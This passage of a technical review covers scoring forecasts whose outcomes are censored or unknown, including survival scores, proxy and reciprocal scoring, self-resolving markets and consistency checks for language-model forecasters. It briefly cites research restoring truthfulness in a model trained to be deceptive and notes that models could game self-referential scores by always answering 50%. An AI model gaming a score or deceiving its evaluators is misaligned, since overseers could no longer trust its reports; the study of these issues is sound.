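| Score (lower is better) | Correct forecaster | Forecaster who expects failure too early |
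|---|---|---|
| CRPS once every product has failed | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| CRPS for products that failed within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| Survival-CRPS at 2 months | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Censored CRPS at 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| Censored log score at 6 months | 0.546 | 0.711 |

The second row repeats the mistake of scoring only resolved questions. The third row uses the survival-CRPS from *Countdown Regression* (2018), which describes it as proper. This score differs from the censored CRPS only in that the second integral continues past the checking time c if the event has happened. Probability that the forecast places after c therefore adds to the loss only if the event has happened. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) points out that, with a fixed checking time, the best strategy is to claim that the event is certain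 to have happened by then. For the ten-year hurricane forecast, moving the last 60% of the probability to year four lowers the expected survival-CRPS from 0.875 to 0.587. The censored CRPS is 0.587 for both reports (own calculations).

A proper score at an early check can still produce a different ranking from the final one. Another of Taggart and colleagues' forecasters had good information but expected failures too late. At six months, this forecaster had a better censored CRPS than an unbiased one with less information (0.380 against 0.440). At twelve months, the order reversed (0.943 against 0.920). Both rankings are correct, because the good information helps most with early failures and the bias does most harm later. An evaluator who publishes a ranking at six months should describe it as a ranking of forecasts for the first six months.

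Researchers in survival analysis, which studies the time until events such as death or machine failure, have used several other improper scores. The most popular is concordance, which measures how often a model puts two cases in the right order. Higher is better, yet Rindt and colleagues constructed a false forecast with a concordance of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the true distribution. They also proved that the censored log score is proper. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 92 recent survival analysis papers and judged that about 72% used measures that did not match their stated aims.

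### When checking times vary

So far, the checking time has been the same for every case. If a benchmark adds questions throughout the year and checks them all on 31 December, each question has its own checking time, measured from when it was added. The evaluator knows that time and can use the same formulas. Medical studies are often harder because patients leave at unpredictable times. Once a patient has had the event, there may be no way to know when that patient would otherwise have left.

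Jonkers and colleagues handle this by averaging the score over the checking times that were still possible. Let G(s) be the probability that the checking time is later than s. For an event at time y, the second part of the censored CRPS becomes

∫ (G(s)/G(y)) × (1 − F(s))² ds, from y onwards

Suppose the ten-year hurricane forecast was equally likely to be checked at year four or year eight, and the hurricane came at year two. The loss would be 1.013 with the earlier check and 1.707 with the later one, so the score is their average, 1.360 (own calculation). The log score needs no averaging, because its formula doesn't depend on the checking time once the event has happened.

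A version of the Brier score common in survival analysis uses the same probabilities to give more weight to cases that remain under observation. It is proper if the weights reflect how checking times vary with each case's characteristics. Most implementations use one set of weights for all cases, and Rindt and colleagues show that a false forecast can then beat the true one (0.204 against 0.220).

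In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) conclude that this weighted Brier score has a further bias, rewarding forecasters for understating the chance of "not yet" if some cases never reach either an event or a check. However, their formula for the expected loss omits those cases. If the evaluator counts them as "not yet", the bias disappears (own calculation).

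### When closing a question depends on the event

All these methods for varying checking times assume that, among cases with the same known characteristics, the checking time carries no information about when the event will happen. A date fixed in advance meets this condition, but knowing each checking time isn't enough to meet it. Jonkers and colleagues tested their method on forecasts of kidney injury in intensive care, where observation ends when a patient leaves the unit or dies. The database records that moment, but it may depend on how ill the patient was in ways that the other data don't capture. The researchers therefore warn against reading the results as estimates of what would have happened after patients left.

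Forecasting questions can fail the condition too. Suppose the evaluator in the two-day example stops following some questions after the first day because the event now looks impossible. For half of the questions still open, the event can indeed no longer happen, and for the other half it has a 40% chance of happening on the second day. The forecaster could not tell the two groups apart at the start, so the honest probability that the event happens within two days is still 36%. But the evaluator sees second-day outcomes only for the half where the event is still possible. Under the censored log score, the forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 52% (own calculation).

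A similar bias would arise if an evaluator published a ranking soon after a surprising event because the event made the ranking interesting. According to Lillelund and colleagues, an evaluator generally cannot tell from the observed data whether independence holds. The evaluator has to judge it from why observation stopped. The safest policy is to follow every question until a date chosen before the forecasts come in.

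### Weights computed from the forecast

Another approach is to score a censored case using probabilities for what would have happened later. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) adapts four standard scores this way. For a case censored at year four, the score is a weighted combination of the losses for possible outcomes. Yanagisawa proves that these scores are proper if the weights come from the true distribution of event times. Nobody knows that distribution, so in practice the weights often come from the forecast itself.

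A yes-or-no question shows the danger. Suppose a system believes 70%, and half of the outcomes are missing at random. If the evaluator replaces each missing outcome with the system's own stated probability p, the expected Brier loss on those questions is p(1 − p), which is zero for a report of 0% or 100%. Combined with the questions that did resolve, the expected loss is

½[(p − 0.7)² + 0.21] + ½p(1 − p) = ½(0.7 − 0.4p)

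This is half the expected absolute error, so it rewards a forecaster for rounding to certainty. The honest report has an expected loss of 0.21, while a report of 100% has only 0.15 (own calculation). Other substitutes for missing outcomes need the same check.

Jonkers and colleagues tested Yanagisawa's scores in four simulations where they knew the true distribution. In each, they compared the true forecast with four false ones on 1,000 cases. The table shows where the true forecast ranked among the five when each forecast was scored with weights taken from that forecast.

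| Score with forecast-based weights | Fixed checking time | Random checking time | Checking time depends on known characteristics | Setting designed to expose the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Brier score at chosen times | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 5th |
| Ranked probability score | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 5th |
| Pinball loss | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |

The ranked probability score is a version of the CRPS for a list of time intervals. In the last setting, half of the events happened in the middle of the period and half at the very end, but observation of 60% of the cases stopped just before the middle. The false forecasts put nearly all their probability at the end. The weights then treated most of the missing events as late too, in agreement with the forecasts. The best of these false forecasts scored 4.60, which is better than the true forecast's 6.25.

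Yanagisawa's scores ranked the true forecast first in every setting when their weights came from the true distribution. The scores of Jonkers and colleagues, which use the distribution of checking times and never the forecast being evaluated, also ranked it first in every setting. An evaluator who doesn't know that distribution can estimate it from separate data, but must then use the same estimate for every forecaster. Poor estimates can still cause errors. When Jonkers and colleagues deliberately ignored the link between checking times and known characteristics, the true forecast ranked first under five of the six combinations of score and estimation method tested. In the sixth, a nearly correct forecast had a slightly better Brier score (0.1273 against 0.1279).

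## Scoring before any outcome is known

Suppose the city asks an AI system whether its harbour will still be usable in 2100, and how many homes last year's storm would have flooded behind a higher sea wall. The harbour's fate will be known too late to reward anyone who forecasts it today, and the number of flooded homes can never be observed because the city didn't build the wall. The censored scores described earlier don't help, since they need at least part of the outcome.

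### Scoring against a proxy

An evaluator can still compare the report with something available now, such as an expert panel's forecast. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, call this substitute a proxy. Let z be the proxy, a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster can't see before reporting. Putting z in place of the outcome in the Brier score gives

expected loss = E[(p − z)²] = (p − E[z])² + variance of z

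The best report is therefore the forecaster's expectation of the proxy. If a system believes the harbour has a 30% chance of remaining usable but expects the panel to say 20%, it gets its best expected score by reporting 20%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the score is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true probability. A forecaster can act only on its own beliefs, so honest reporting is its best strategy only if it believes the proxy is unbiased. The proxy can still be wrong on individual questions. The outcome itself is an unbiased proxy that is always 0 or 1.

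An average of several forecasts is often too close to 50%. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two forecasters each see a different private flip of the coin, then forecast the chance that the next public flip lands heads. A forecaster who saw heads should say 68%. If both saw heads, their combined evidence supports about 76%, but their average is still 68%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore push the average m away from 50%, using m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 70% into 84%.

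They tested this proxy on forecasts from a geopolitical tournament by trying to identify the better of two forecasters. Brier scores based on the outcomes of 30 questions identified the better one with an estimated probability of 82%, compared with 73% for scores against the proxy. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, probably because luck strongly affects scores based on so few outcomes.

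*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes how an evaluator who knows how often a proxy is wrong can correct scores for its errors. Suppose a panel's yes-or-no verdict is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the truth. A forecast of 90% then gets a corrected Brier loss of −0.257 if the panel says yes and 1.077 if it says no. If the true answer is yes, these average 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01, which is the ordinary Brier loss (own calculation). The error rate is hard to find. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes estimating it from all the forecasters' predictions on many questions. If the forecasters share a mistake, their agreement will probably make the panel look more reliable than it is.

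Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need a proxy. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper score still rewards honest reporting if the evaluator checks a report with only a small probability. Someone who wants forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate can pay for one replication, chosen at random, and score only that forecast. This works when answers are expensive to find, but not when they can't be found yet, as with the harbour in 2100.

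### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest proxy is one other forecaster's answer. Lehmann gives the example of two people who earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. One of them recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other will, so she writes "lynx".

Probabilities have the same problem. In the coin example, a forecaster who saw heads thinks there is a 68% chance that the other forecaster saw heads too. She therefore expects the other's honest report to average 0.68 × 68% + 0.32 × 32%, or 56%. If her pay falls with the squared distance between the two reports, she should say 56% instead of 68%. The other forecaster can reason the same way, so the first should move even closer to 50%. Repeating the argument takes both of them to 50%, the probability they would have given before either flip (own calculation). They would earn just as much by reporting any other number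 they had agreed on in advance.

The problem shrinks if the reference forecaster knows more. The forecaster who saw heads expects the reference's honest report to average 65% if the reference has seen five flips, and 67% if it has seen ten (own calculation). Both methods below rely on a well-informed reference.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters with strong track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize decreases with the squared error of that prediction. If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question well and can't identify a bias in its answers, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate for the question.

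Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers may put in little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if all their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search. But if everyone knows that one of them always does careful research, and expects careful research to lead to the same answer, the others must also research carefully to win.

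Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other team has missed. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Their formal model also assumes that forecasters start with no shared expectation about the answer. If they do share one, they could be pulled towards it, as in the coin example.

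The first study tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes. The reciprocal scoring group competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was entered in a random prize draw. The main measure was the standardised squared error of the stated medians, where lower is better. The typical participant scored −0.53 with outcome-based prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the first two scores was not significant.

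On a secondary measure that used five percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome-based scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). But this measure can't show which group gave better ranges, because it added up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, and a forecaster would do best by stating the same number five times. Lehmann adds that the participants predicted a separate panel of experts, rather than a second team like their own, and may have treated the panel as a close substitute for the truth.

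The second study used the method on questions that would never resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies. The question specified that the government would introduce each policy immediately. Asking instead for deaths "if a mask mandate passes" would have mixed up cause and effect, because a mandate is more likely when deaths are high.

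The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' overall median for deaths in 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, while the actual figure was just under 379,000, near their 75th percentile. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the total was already just under 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had read many of the same models and news reports, so they could agree and still be wrong. Seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

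In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the same method for long-range questions about catastrophes. But Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting beliefs without outcomes, finds the evidence for them limited and generally weak, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

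Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecaster in a sequence as the reference. The market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and state a probability p.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the last stated probability, r, becomes the reference.
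4. The final k forecasters receive a flat fee.
5. Everyone else receives r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)), where p₀ is the report just before theirs.

The payment is the improvement in log score (higher is better) over the previous report, averaged as if the event happened with probability r. Because r stands in for the outcome, this average is a cross-entropy, which compares one probability distribution with another.

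The reference sees every earlier report, so forecasters no longer have a reason to shade their reports towards 50%. If a forecaster reports honestly and later forecasters believe the report, the forecaster's expectation of r equals its own belief. But a forecaster might now try to mislead the reference. Suppose the market stands at 50% and a forecaster's evidence justifies 60%. It could report 80%, as if it had stronger evidence, hoping to raise r as well. The table shows the expected payments if each later forecaster has independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time (own calculations).

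| Later forecasters, including the reference | Honest report of 60% | Claim of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference copies the report) | 0.020 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.020 | −0.002 |

With four later forecasters, their evidence outweighs the false claim, and an honest report earns more. The last few forecasters therefore get a flat fee, because too little new evidence arrives after their reports. Since the market closes at random, forecasters don't know whether they are among the last few. If the designer wants about 20 scored forecasters and k is 4, the market should close with probability 1/24 after each report. Each forecaster then has a 16% chance of getting the flat fee (own calculation).

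Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by being the only one to misreport. They assume that forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, share the same starting beliefs, have evidence that is independent given the true answer, and each add at least a minimum amount of information. Weak evidence makes k much larger. In their bound, a forecaster's influence on the reference shrinks by 20% with each later forecaster if that forecaster's evidence is right 80% of the time, but by only 2% if it is right 60% of the time (own calculation).

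The market has other equilibria. In one, everyone repeats the previous probability, but then all the scored payments are zero because nobody improves on it. Srinivasan and colleagues leave empirical tests to future work, and there appears to be no published trial with language models.

### Consistency checks

An evaluator can also look for contradictions among a forecaster's own answers, without any reference. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten such checks. The negation check requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. The conditional check requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q.

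As in the Dutch books described earlier, the size of a violation is a guaranteed betting profit, but here the bets are against a market maker that uses log scores. For the negation check, with stated probabilities a for the event and b for its opposite, it is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Answers of 50% to a question and 60% to its negation give a violation of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but their violation is 0.057 (own calculation) because the log score penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

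They tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles. They then compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P, and Q given P | 0.92 | 0.71 |
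| Chain of two conditionals | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either P or Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks are the most informative, and some of the others are almost useless. The combined correlations are less impressive given that the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency may therefore mostly indicate which models are more capable. Another measure of violations, based on statistical noise, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues don't guarantee that the pattern will hold for later models.

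Coherent answers can still be wrong, as Andrews and Sarkar pointed out. Some checks are also easy to pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%. This may be part of why the conditional check is more informative.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's answers until they agreed with one another. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on the Brier score. Training a model on consistency alone could have the same result. The checks are more useful for finding faults in long-range forecasts, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in 2028.

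### When the forecaster and the reference are similar models

A reference panel of AI systems would be inexpensive to run and always available, but it can't reveal mistakes it shares with the forecaster. Suppose the harbour's true chance is 30%, and every model in the panel gives 60% because all of them learned from the same mistaken reports. A forecasting model that shares the error expects the panel to agree with it, so it has no incentive to misreport, and it gets a perfect score by giving its own estimate. A more accurate model that gives 30% loses 0.09, and if it knows the panel's answers, it scores best by giving 60% as well.

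Recent tests suggest that such errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

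Numeric answers show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough estimation questions. Errors correlated at 0.83 on average between pairs of models, or about 0.65 when extreme questions had less influence. Across four datasets, averaging the models reduced bias by a factor of only 1.00 to 1.65, compared with 2.83 to 3.87 if their biases had been independent.

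For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Errors can correlate because forecasters are scored against the same outcomes, as well as because they share training data. If error is the stated probability minus the outcome, two people who forecast fair coin flips by adding independent random noise of about 20 percentage points to 50% have errors that correlate at 0.86 (own calculation). The comparison with humans is meaningful only if the human studies used similar questions and the same definition of error.

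Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put copies of Llama 3.1 8B into a simulated market. If errors have a correlation of ρ, then N forecasters are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.70, ten copies are worth 1.4, and no number of copies can be worth more than 1/0.70, or 1.43. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them worth 2.2. Much of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions concerned common misconceptions instead of future events, which may have inflated the figures.

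In a self-resolving market, copies of one model with the same evidence add almost no independent information, so the market is close to the first row of the payment table, where exaggeration is most profitable. A designer could give each copy different documents or mix model families.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) also offers evidence for using models as references. Twelve AI agents rated one another's answers, and their ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.90 on a test of truthfulness and 0.87 on school mathematics. The agents' ratings of themselves correlated at only 0.54 on the truthfulness test. The paper warns that a group can agree and still be wrong, and that the agents' familiarity with these well-known tests may have improved the results.

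Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward information instead of agreement. One model's answer earns credit for how much it helps a second model to predict a third model's answer:

reward = ln(probability of the third answer, given the first) − ln(probability of the third answer alone)

A well-informed model can earn a high reward without giving the same answers as the others, because understanding a hard problem often helps in predicting others' mistakes. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same starting beliefs, and approximately so if the pool is large and its members' beliefs come from the same population. When they used the reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, it recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model making the predictions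 had only 0.135 billion parameters. However, the method scores answers rather than stated probabilities, and a misconception shared by most of the pool would still help to predict the other answers.

### Later forecasts and past questions

An evaluator who can't wait until 2100 for an outcome may be able to wait a year and compare today's forecast with the same system's later one. If the system's beliefs are coherent, its present forecast equals the average of its possible future forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. For example, a system that forecasts 30% now might assign a one-third chance to forecasting 50% next year and a two-thirds chance to forecasting 20%. By the system's own probabilities, the later forecast is therefore an unbiased proxy for the outcome. But a model trained only on this score could get a perfect result by forecasting 50% every year, so a developer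 would also have to train it on questions that have real outcomes.

Questions that have already resolved provide outcomes immediately. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had a model write several lines of reasoning, each ending in a forecast, for questions that had already resolved on Polymarket, a prediction market. Training then favoured the reasoning whose forecast was closer to the outcome. The test used only questions that resolved after 25 December 2024.

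The risk is leakage, where a model has already seen the answer. The usual precaution, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows, is to use questions that resolve after the model's training data ends. Without it, many answers can leak. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, screening for leaks reduced the set from 568 questions to 414. If a model remembered the answers to all the removed questions and had a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest, its overall score would be 0.146 (own calculation). Leaked answers do more harm in training, because they reward the model for certainty it can't justify on new questions. A search tool can also leak answers if it returns articles published after the forecast date.

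Strict dating limits how far ahead forecasts can be tested. If a model's training data ended six months ago, clean questions about the past can test forecasts only up to six months ahead. An older model allows a longer test, but its results may not carry over to a newer one. Questions about simulated worlds can be resolved at once and avoid leaked news, but a model that forecasts a game well may not do as well on a real harbour.

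### Beyond yes-or-no questions

Proxy scoring extends to every kind of answer in principle. The evaluator asks the reference for a full distribution, draws a random value from it, and treats that value as the outcome. The evaluator can then score a range with the interval score, a numeric distribution with the CRPS, and a joint distribution with the energy score. With a strictly proper score, the forecaster does best by reporting the average of the distributions it thinks the reference might state. That average matches the forecaster's own belief only if the reference is unbiased about the whole distribution, including its spread and the dependence between quantities. If the reference panel is overconfident, forecasters would score better by giving ranges that are too narrow.

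Published methods cover only some types of question. Karger and colleagues asked for five percentiles, and in the second study scored each one against the other team's median for the same percentile. Paleka and colleagues tested only yes-or-no questions, though they say their approach could extend to general distributions. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest running a separate market for each category, or dividing a numeric scale into yes-or-no questions. They warn that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit this way, and those probabilities matter most for a sea wall.
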